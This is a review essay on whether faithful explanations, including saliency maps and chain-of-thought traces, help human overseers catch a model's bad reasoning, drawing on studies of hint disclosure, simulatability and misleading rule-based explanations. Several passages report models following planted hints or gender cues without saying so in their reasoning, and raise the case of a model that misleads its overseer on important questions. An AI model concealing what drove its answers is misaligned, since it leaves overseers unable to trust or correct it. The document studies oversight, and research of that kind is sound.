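# Do more faithful explanations help people catch a model's bad reasoning?

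## What a faithful explanation is and how catching errors is measured

Many AI systems give people an answer along with an explanation, which purports to show what led the system to its output. A hospital's image classifier may come with a saliency map, which marks the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered most to the output. A chatbot will justify an answer if someone asks it to, and this justification is called a post-hoc explanation. Most recent language models also write out their working before they answer, in a text that researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

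Explanations matter for safety because somebody, the overseer, usually has to decide whether to accept a model's output. The law increasingly requires an overseer. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. An overseer who can see why a system refused a loan ought to catch more of its mistakes than one who sees only the refusal, provided that the explanation is accurate and that its accuracy helps the overseer. Researchers can test an explanation's accuracy without human readers, but good results on those tests don't show whether accuracy helps the people who read it.

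### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. With a different postcode and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved it. The explanation "Refused because debt is high relative to income" is plausible, because any loan officer would accept it, but unfaithful, because it misstates why the model refused the loan. "Refused because of postcode" is faithful, but most officers would think it a poor reason to refuse anybody. If debt really had driven the score, the explanation about debt would have been both faithful and plausible.

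"Convincing" is ambiguous here. The officer who finds the postcode explanation unconvincing may doubt that it describes the model, or may believe it and conclude that the model should not be making this decision. Only in the second case has the officer caught the model's bad reasoning.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. So researchers change the input and observe how the output changes. In *Walk the Talk*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and often age, but never gender.

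Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each concept in a question, such as age, gender or skills, they estimate its causal effect, which is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, when only that concept changes. They also estimate how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two estimates across all the concepts in the question. It is high when explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer, and lower when they leave out a concept with a large effect.

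A score of this kind fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will mislead on some inputs. The useful question is how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task. An experiment that compares "faithful" with "unfaithful" explanations is comparing more faithful ones with less faithful ones.

People's performance with an explanation does not show whether the explanation is faithful. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would catch more errors, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. An experiment on whether faithfulness helps therefore has to establish faithfulness by other means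 and then vary it.

### What there is to catch

The most obvious fault is a wrong answer, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. A second is a right answer reached by bad reasoning, as when two mistakes in a repayment calculation cancel out. Checking the outcome won't reveal these mistakes, and mistakes in the next calculation may not cancel out. The third is a hidden influence, such as the postcode, the nurse's gender, or a hint about what the user would like to hear. Any single answer may still look defensible, and the influence may be detectable only across many cases.

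An explanation can be faithful to a bad process, and it should help most when it is, because it then contains evidence that the answer alone lacks. An unfaithful explanation replaces that evidence with a plausible reason. When the process is sound, a faithful explanation mainly confirms an answer that the overseer would probably have accepted anyway. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who believes that it reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

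Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not be enough for a reader to catch an error. A model that has the wrong dose for a drug can faithfully report that it relied on that dose, but only a reader who knows the right dose will notice the error.

### From explanation to caught error

A faithful explanation does not catch anything by itself. Four things have to happen:

1. The explanation carries information about what drove the output.
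2. The reader extracts that information, which means reading the relevant part and understanding it.
3. The reader recognises that what it describes is a fault.
4. The reader acts, by rejecting the output, correcting it or reporting the model.

Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence, drawing on research on human oversight in general. In their framework, monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervention then requires that the overseer be able to act and that the action be feasible. A radiologist who spots the software's mistake but has no authority to overrule it has monitored successfully but can't intervene to protect the patient.

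Faithfulness concerns the first step, extraction. It may make this step harder, since the actual reasons for a model's output can be long or strange. Researchers sometimes test extraction separately by asking whether a reader can predict what the model would do on a related input, a property they call simulatability. Recognition depends on what the reader knows and which standard applies. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that nobody can detect unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness.

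The chance that an explanation leads a reader to catch an error is the product of the chances of success at each step, so a large improvement in faithfulness may add few catches. In an invented example, an explanation reveals the fault in 40% of flawed cases, and readers extract what it reveals half the time, recognise the fault in half of those cases, and act on 90% of the faults they recognise. The explanation then leads to a catch in 9% of flawed cases (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9). Doubling its faithfulness, so that it reveals the fault in 80% of cases, raises the figure to 18%, a gain of nine percentage points that a small study could easily miss. A null result may therefore mean either that faithfulness does not matter or that readers lost the information at a later step. Readers also catch some errors without help from the explanation, because they know the answer or can look it up, so a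 raw count of catches includes some that the explanation did not cause.

### Detection, false alarms and discrimination

One measure of success is the detection rate, the share of flawed outputs that people flag or reject. Its complement is overreliance, the share they accept. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that people flag, is also needed because someone who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

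Langer and colleagues propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two things that determine both rates. One is sensitivity, or discrimination: how well a person tells flawed outputs from sound ones. The other is response bias, a general readiness to flag. The usual measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52, and z(0.4) is about −0.25.

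The formula assumes that each answer gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, and that these impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for sound answers and a higher value, d′, for flawed ones. The overseer flags any answer whose impression of wrongness exceeds a threshold t. The false-alarm rate is the share of the sound-answer curve above t, so its z-value is −t. The detection rate is the share of the flawed-answer curve above t, so its z-value is d′ − t. Subtracting the first z-value from the second cancels t and leaves d′. A more suspicious overseer has a lower t and flags more answers of both kinds, but the distance between the curves stays the same.

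Now let people review 100 answers, 50 wrong and 50 right, under four invented conditions.

| Condition | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Correct decisions out of 100 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 65 | 0.78 |
| Reassuring explanation | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 65 | 0.78 |
| Alarming explanation | 40 of 50 (80%) | 26 of 50 (52%) | 64 | 0.79 |
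| Discriminating explanation | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80 | 1.68 |

The reassuring explanation makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors, and they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The alarming explanation raises the detection rate by ten points, which would count as a success in a study that reported only overreliance, but it barely changes discrimination. Making people more suspicious may still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a needless check, but a warning label might have the same effect. Only the discriminating explanation helps people separate good answers from bad.

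*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) treats a d′ of 0 as no ability to discriminate and a d′ of 3 as close to perfect. Its participants averaged 0.90 when sorting real faces from synthetic ones with guidance that was sometimes wrong.

The reassuring pattern has appeared in experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a study in which 131 students accepted or rejected a system's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. The advice was right 75% of the time, and students were more accurate when the display showed more fully how the system had reached it. But in two earlier studies from the same group, fuller displays also biased people towards agreeing, and the gain in discrimination came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice. The paper also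 cites work by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice and lowered their discrimination overall.

d′ doesn't account for how common errors are. Experiments often include many wrong answers so that there are enough errors to count. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong, a reader with the discriminating explanation would flag 4 of them along with 19 correct ones. The d′ would still be 1.68, but 19 of the 23 flags would be false alarms.

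Many studies ask people how much they trust the system instead of counting any of this. Trust ratings are a poor substitute, partly because they predict behaviour only weakly. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about trust in AI-generated health advice and tested it on 385 people in the UK. Participants decided how urgently a described patient needed care, read an AI's advice and then decided again. Among those whose first decision differed from the advice, scores on trust questionnaires correlated between 0.07 and 0.35 with whether they switched to it. Even a correlation of 0.35 explains only about 12% of the variation in switching.

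Even if the correlation were perfect, a measure that tracks acceptance would rank the reassuring explanation first. In the table, people accept 45 answers with no explanation, 50 with the discriminating one and 55 with the reassuring one. The measure should instead show whether reliance changes with the quality of the advice, as the review of earlier research in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026) also concludes. Lower trust is no better as a target. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports an experiment with a mock-up image classifier in which fostering distrust of its erroneous advice did not improve people's performance.

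### How often current models' explanations are unfaithful

The most common test of a reasoning trace uses a planted hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches its answer to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers whose trace does so.

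Chen and colleagues ran an influential version of the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They found disclosure rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young extended the test to twelve models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In Young's results, the disclosure rate was 79.4% when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

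These figures are less precise than they look. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double what Chen and colleagues had found, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader criterion for disclosure. Two automated ways of scoring the same transcripts gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The finding that every model tested leaves some influences unmentioned seems more solid.

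Which text the overseer sees also matters. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. An overseer who reads only the answer and its justification therefore misses most of what the trace discloses.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, asked when something can influence a model's answer without appearing in its trace. They compared two kinds of hint on eleven models. The simple hint gave the answer in a tag next to the question. The complex hint told the model to add the alphabet positions of X and D, counting A as 0, and take the remainder after division by four (23 + 3 = 26, remainder 2, hence option C). The idea is that a model unable to do the sum in a single pass through its network must do it in the trace, where a reader can see it. Emmons and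 colleagues had tested this idea on Google's Gemini models in 2025.

All eleven models followed simple hints more often than they chose the same option with no hint, often without mentioning them. The rate at which they followed hints without disclosing it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points in the least affected models and by 38 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this excess fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B still had an excess of 17 points, but it was given a different complex hint from the others. We cannot tell from this experiment whether a model ignored a complex hint because it failed to decode it or because it was less inclined to follow a hint once it had to reason openly.

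If the pattern extends beyond planted hints, reasoning traces will tend to show slips in long calculations but can omit a bias towards one gender or towards the user's opinion, because such a bias can shape an answer without any calculation. Traces would then be least reliable for helping an overseer detect hidden influences, which are also the hardest faults to see from the answer alone.

Tests with planted hints may overstate how faithful models' explanations are, because researchers usually put the hints in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models cues to a user's preferences, such as political leanings. Some cues came in the message and others through a tool, such as one the model used to open an email. Among answers that followed the preference, every model's trace was less likely to record the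 decision to tailor the answer when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the message. It was also less likely to do so when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

Few comparable figures exist for the newest systems. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Planted hints test only for justifications that a model composes after its answer is fixed. They are not designed to detect traces whose words do not describe the computation they support, or reasoning encoded in word choices that no human reader would notice. Davies and Bearman also report that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes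 "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and suggests that its traces are less faithful than those of an earlier model in some scenarios.

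## Whether a faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model

If a loan officer reads that a model refused an applicant because of their postcode, the officer should expect the model to approve the same applicant at a different address. If the stated reason is debt, the officer should expect another refusal. Researchers can test explanations by checking predictions like these. If an explanation makes an observer's predictions more accurate, the observer probably learned something about the model from it, but may still not recognise a fault.

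### The prediction test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test in five steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second patient who resembles the first but differs in, say, age.
3. An observer sees both patients and the model's first answer, and predicts its answer for the second patient.
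4. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The model answers for the second patient, and the researchers score both predictions.

A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even if the model is wrong about the patient.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this property counterfactual simulatability and measured two aspects of it. An explanation has generality if it lets people infer what the model would do on inputs other than the one it explains. It has precision if those inferences match what the model does. The researchers scored only predictions that people made with the explanation. But someone who knows some medicine can often predict a competent model's answers without help, so a high score may have little to do with the explanation. Step 3 adds the missing baseline, which is how well people predict the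 model without the explanation.

The second input has to stay close to the first. Mayne and colleagues take an example from the earlier work, in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

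To compare models that differ in how predictable they are, Mayne and colleagues use a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. Suppose observers predict 70% of the model's answers correctly without the explanation and 78% with it. They have gained 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is about 0.27, which means the explanation cut their errors by about 27%. Observers who started at 90% would have the same NSG if they reached 92.7%. An NSG of 1 means every prediction made with the explanation is correct, 0 means the explanation makes no difference, and a negative value means it makes predictions worse.

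### What model observers gain

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. They turned records from seven public datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, into questions with two possible answers. In six of the datasets, they paired each record with another real record that differed in at most two features. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. The seven datasets gave 7,000 pairs. The observers were five language models.

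Every model's explanations helped, with NSG ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Averaged over models, NSG was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for the moral dilemmas (6.0%). Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, which accounts for part of the shortfall from 100% regardless of the explanations. By sampling many answers from two of the models, the researchers estimated the best NSG that any observer could reach. The estimate was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, against a measured 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, against a measured 34.9%.

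Mayne and colleagues tested whether the gain comes from the model's knowledge of itself by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, but the substitutes still produced 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations. In the GPT-5 family, for instance, self-explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%.

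This result may arise because models that learn from similar data decide in similar ways, so one model's reasons could describe another's decision fairly accurately. Or the explanation may help by pointing out facts about the task that any observer could use. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found signs of the second effect. They had GPT-5-mini predict how three small open models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Reasoning traces from Meta's Llama 3 raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models. In one case, a trace included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, though it could have noticed the omission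 from the passage alone.

NSG therefore measures how useful an explanation is for prediction, which depends only partly on whether the explanation is a faithful report of one particular model. It also depends on how the explanation is presented. Hong and Roth used a separate method to find the sentence that most influenced each answer. When they put that sentence into a fixed template, accuracy rose by 9.9 to 16.9 points. When a language model rewrote the evidence as a single fluent sentence, the gain was only 1.7 to 2.4 points. Both conditions used the same method to pick out the evidence, so the smaller gain came from the wording.

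Some explanations also mislead observers, which an average can obscure. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Among the ten models for which they list figures, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, and in roughly 7% for the frontier models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. An overseer who believed the stated principle would have ruled out gender, the influence they needed to catch.

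In these results, language models read the explanations. Unlike a person, a language model won't skip parts of the text out of boredom, and it may reason similarly to the model it is predicting. NSG measured this way shows that the explanations contain predictive information and that a machine can extract it. Mayne and colleagues did not test whether a person can, so that question remains open.

### What people gain

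The best evidence on whether recent text explanations help people predict a model is a small study by the same Vienna researchers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how a "robot" (GPT-4) would answer yes/no questions. Volunteers saw the robot's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation, first without and then with an explanation from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of 5%. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

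Language models that did the same task gained far more from explanations than the volunteers did, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one, averaged over a larger set of explanations and questions. The models could decline to guess and the volunteers could not, so some of the models' gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. On the questions that volunteers answered, the model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. A high NSG with model observers is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

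The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they contained a rule that applied to the new question. One mentioned that American schools give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to work out how the robot would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not discussed, volunteers had no basis for a prediction. Some explanations misled them. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case of a persuasive detail leading someone away from a correct guess. Higher confidence with almost no gain in accuracy is bad for oversight, since confident people have less reason to check.

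Explanations raised the volunteers' scores by six points when the new question spelled out background facts and lowered them by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the question. With 100 predictions for each kind of question, these differences are too small to rank the kinds. The study compares explanations with no explanation, and Hong and Roth did not measure how faithful GPT-4's explanations were, so the result doesn't show whether more faithful ones would have helped more.

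In older experiments, on simpler models and other kinds of explanation, people's predictions had improved only in some cases. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five methods on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simpler model, helped people predict classifications of tabular data. A prototype-based method helped them predict the effect of a change to the input. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

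Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked 1,150 people to predict a classifier's output across three settings and found that the usefulness of saliency maps varied widely between them. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reports that the maps helped people discover that a classifier relied on a bias and learn how it told similar leaves apart, but did not help them understand why it confused classes such as two similar species of fox. A map shows which part of an image the classifier used, and that part is probably the fox even when the classifier gets the species wrong.

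### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Predicting when a model will be wrong is closer to catching its errors. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people a photograph and two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and asked which label an image classifier had chosen. A control group saw only the photograph and labels. Another group also saw saliency maps and four training images that the researchers had chosen to help people predict the classifier.

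Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier saw what they saw. They predicted 85.3% of its correct answers but only 32.5% of its errors. With explanations they predicted more of the errors and fewer of the correct answers. If we treat a prediction that the classifier is wrong as a flag, we can calculate d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, from the group averages:

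| | No explanation | Examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Correct answers flagged | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| d′ | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy in the experiment | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Accuracy if the classifier were right 90% of the time | 80.0% | 75.4% |

The explanations barely improved people's ability to tell the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. They mainly made people more likely to expect a mistake, which raised accuracy in this experiment because the classifier was wrong on two images out of three. If the classifier had been right 90% of the time, and people had spotted its mistakes and doubted its correct answers at the same rates, the explanations would have lowered their accuracy by almost five percentage points.

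The separate effect of saliency maps looks even more like a general tendency to expect errors, whether or not the model is right. Across all conditions, which involved 631 people, maps raised the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of correctly predicting an error by 0.43 and lowered the log-odds of correctly predicting a correct answer by 0.56. Log-odds serve here much as z-values do in d′. The loss is at least as large as the gain, so on this scale the maps did not help people tell errors from correct answers.

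By contrast, helpful training images raised the log-odds of predicting the model's correct answers by 0.77 compared with randomly chosen images, and had no clear effect on predicting its errors. They therefore helped people tell correct answers from errors, though the improvement came from recognising the correct ones. Neither kind of image made a significant difference compared with showing none.

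Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of how people read saliency maps. People start by assuming that the classifier will decide as they would. They then compare its map with the one they would have drawn to justify each label. Using Bayes' rule, the theory combines the two:

P(label | map, image) ∝ P(map | label, image) × P(label | image)

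The last term is the reader's expectation before seeing the map. The term before it falls exponentially as the map becomes less similar to the one the reader would draw for that label:

P(map | label, image) = λ exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

Here λ controls how quickly the probability falls. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader is 80% sure the classifier will label an image "toaster" rather than "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one the reader would draw for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one for "quill". With λ set at 5, the map favours "quill" by a factor of exp(5 × 0.5), or about 12. The odds on "toaster" drop from 4 to 1 in favour to about 3 to 1 against, which leaves the reader about 25% sure of it. When the researchers fitted the theory to 89 real images, its predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's responses.

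If the theory is right, readers catch an error when the map looks odd to them. A classifier that recognises ships by the water around them will produce odd maps, and a reader may notice. But if a classifier focuses on the right animal and names the wrong species, its map will look sensible. When a classifier reaches the right answer from unexpected pixels, the map will raise a false alarm, and a more faithful map would make that more likely.

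### Whether automatic scores predict human performance

Experiments with people are slow and costly, so developers often rank explanation methods by automatic scores. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether such scores predict how well people do. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and said whether the label was right. Some also saw a saliency map. The correlations between three automatic scores for the maps and people's accuracy on the same images ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. Even the highest correlation would explain only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

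All three scores compare the map with a box that a person has drawn around the object in the photograph. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the map and the box share, divided by the total area they cover together. The Pointing Game only checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside the box. For the classifier that recognises ships by the water, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly, while an unfaithful map of the hull would score well. So these scores measure agreement with human expectations, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

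The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether faithful maps help. They also come only from photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, because the boxes mark the true object. People can only succeed on those photographs by accepting the label, so the correlations provide no evidence about whether the maps help people catch errors.

Other automatic scores are meant to measure faithfulness, for example by checking how the output changes when researchers hide the highlighted pixels. Müller reports that these scores also tend to diverge from the results of experiments with people, and cites Colin and colleagues among others. This evidence is more relevant, but the scores may be poor measures of faithfulness.

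In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined a common score for the faithfulness of reasoning traces. The score is calculated by removing one step of a trace at a time and recording how far the probability of the answer shifts. A large shift is supposed to mean that the answer depended on the written steps. They compared the score with human annotators' labels on 633 traces. Given a random pair of one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the score ranked the faithful one higher only 35% of the time, less often than chance. This may be because a model that has properly solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing. Annotators can misjudge faithfulness, but the researchers found the same reversal on traces where they had planted a hint and so knew that it had changed the answer.

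Müller also gives the broadest view of how saliency maps affect human performance, in a review of 68 studies. Of these, 47 compared giving people a map with giving them no explanation. Benefits appeared in 55.3% of the 47, null effects in 70.2% and harm in 29.8%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a study could have different results in different conditions. Counting studies ignores the size of each effect, and barely half of the 68 reported statistical tests.

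The effect of the maps depended on the task. When people had to predict or evaluate the classifier, maps tended to help when it was wrong. When people had to classify the image themselves, maps helped only when the classifier was right. This second pattern is a problem for an overseer who must decide about a patient's scan rather than about the software. Müller also found that maps often made people agree with the classifier more without making them more accurate.

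The studies in the review predate 2025, and most concern networks that classify photographs. They show one way explanations can fail people, but not how well people interpret the explanations that current language models write.

### Whether anyone can test self-explanations

All of this assumes that researchers can tell whether a language model's explanation is faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests are unsuited to measuring this. The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question. Tiny changes to the prompt, such as a missing comma, can change the answer independently of the edit that researchers meant to test. And deleting the words that an explanation cites may not show whether the model relied on them, because it may answer from general knowledge or react to how strange the edited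 text is.

Predictive gain partly addresses these problems. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much the models' inconsistency limits the score, and found that it explains less than half of the shortfall. They also avoided strange text by using real records. Sensitivity to prompts remains a problem, since a model that changes its answer because of a comma is hard to predict even when its explanation is faithful. But this sensitivity adds errors to predictions made both with and without the explanation, so it is more likely to hide a gain than to create one.

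Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this work but set simulatability aside in a footnote, describing it as a notion based on faithfulness and plausibility. They also doubt that models have any access to the processes behind their answers. But self-explanations beat other models' explanations by 1.7 points even in the Gemma 3 family, whose models write no reasoning trace to draw on. This small margin suggests that models may have slight access to those processes.

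A positive average gain gives only limited assurance. Mayne and colleagues note that safety-critical uses may need worst-case guarantees, and that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A model with such an incentive could explain itself accurately on thousands of routine questions and get a high NSG, while misleading its overseer on the few important ones.

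## Experiments that compare faithful with unfaithful explanations

An explanation can let people predict a model's outputs almost perfectly and still misstate what the model uses to produce them. To test directly whether this matters for oversight, researchers could give one group a faithful explanation and another group an unfaithful explanation of the same output, then count how often each group catches the model's bad reasoning. They have seldom done this. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of experiments on trust in AI, found that almost none had examined the effect of an explanation's fidelity, an older word for faithfulness. A handful of later studies come closer to this test, but most used small, now outdated classifiers, and most measured trust.

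### Matching a model's outputs while hiding its reasons

Some researchers use "fidelity" in a narrower sense. They explain a complex model with a short list of rules that imitates it, and score the rules by how often the two agree:

fidelity = 1 − (share of cases where the rules and the model disagree)

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation made of rules can get a perfect score for predicting a model's outputs while naming a factor the model doesn't use. In their proof, two features always have the same value in the data. The model approves a case when the second feature is zero or more, but according to the explanation, it does so when the first is zero or more. Because the two features never differ, the explanation predicts every output correctly.

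Suppose that everyone north of a town's river belongs to one ethnic group and everyone south of it to another. A bank's model refuses loans by ethnic group, but the explanation attributes the refusals to the applicant's address. The explanation predicts every decision in the bank's records correctly. It would fail for a southerner who moved north, but the records contain no such person, so the fidelity score doesn't reveal the fault. Exposing the fault requires changing one feature while holding the other fixed, as Matton and colleagues did when they swapped the genders of two candidates for a nursing job. If the model instead used only addresses, an explanation that attributed the refusals to ethnic group would score just as well, and an overseer who believed it would object to the wrong feature.

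Features in real data rarely match so exactly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. Take a model that uses race, and define:

- e, how often the model disagrees with the best set of rules that may mention race
- r, how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that does not use race
- a, the extra disagreement that comes from keeping race out of the rules that describe the substitute

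Then there is a set of rules that never mentions race and disagrees with the original model in at most e + 2r + a of cases. The bound counts r twice because the proof goes from the model to the substitute and back. If e and r are each 1% and a is 0.5%, the rules disagree with the model in at most 3.5% of cases, so their fidelity is at least 96.5%. The value of r is small whenever other features, such as postcode, together reveal a person's race.

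### Hiding race and gender in a bail model

To test whether such rules mislead people, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students with some knowledge of bail. In the United States, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a model can estimate the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. The students first said which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and should not use. Race and gender topped the list of facts to exclude, while earlier time in jail and missed court dates topped the list to include. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The model was itself a list of rules, so they could also show it to people directly.

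Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail time and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
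| Second explanation | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

The students did not know that some explanations left things out, although a notice warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The reasons students gave mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

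The question was about trust, but the answers approximate a detection rate. The model was flawed by the students' own standard, so refusing to deploy it counts as catching the flaw. About nine in ten students refused when the rules they saw mentioned race and gender, but only one to three in ten did when the rules omitted them. The explanation that mentioned race and gender was not entirely faithful, since it also cited jail time and missed court dates, which the model ignored. Accurately disclosing a factor the students objected to was still enough for most of them to reject the model.

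The bias was easy to recognize in this experiment, because the students had already named race and gender as unacceptable and both appeared explicitly in the rules. Every student also judged the same biased model, so we cannot tell how many would have rejected a fair one too.

Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the remedy makes sense because whoever produces the explanation has less control over what it leaves out when the overseer chooses the question.

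### Comparing faithful explanations with random ones

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their misleading rules to please the reader. Other researchers have compared faithful explanations with ones that contain little or no information about the model.

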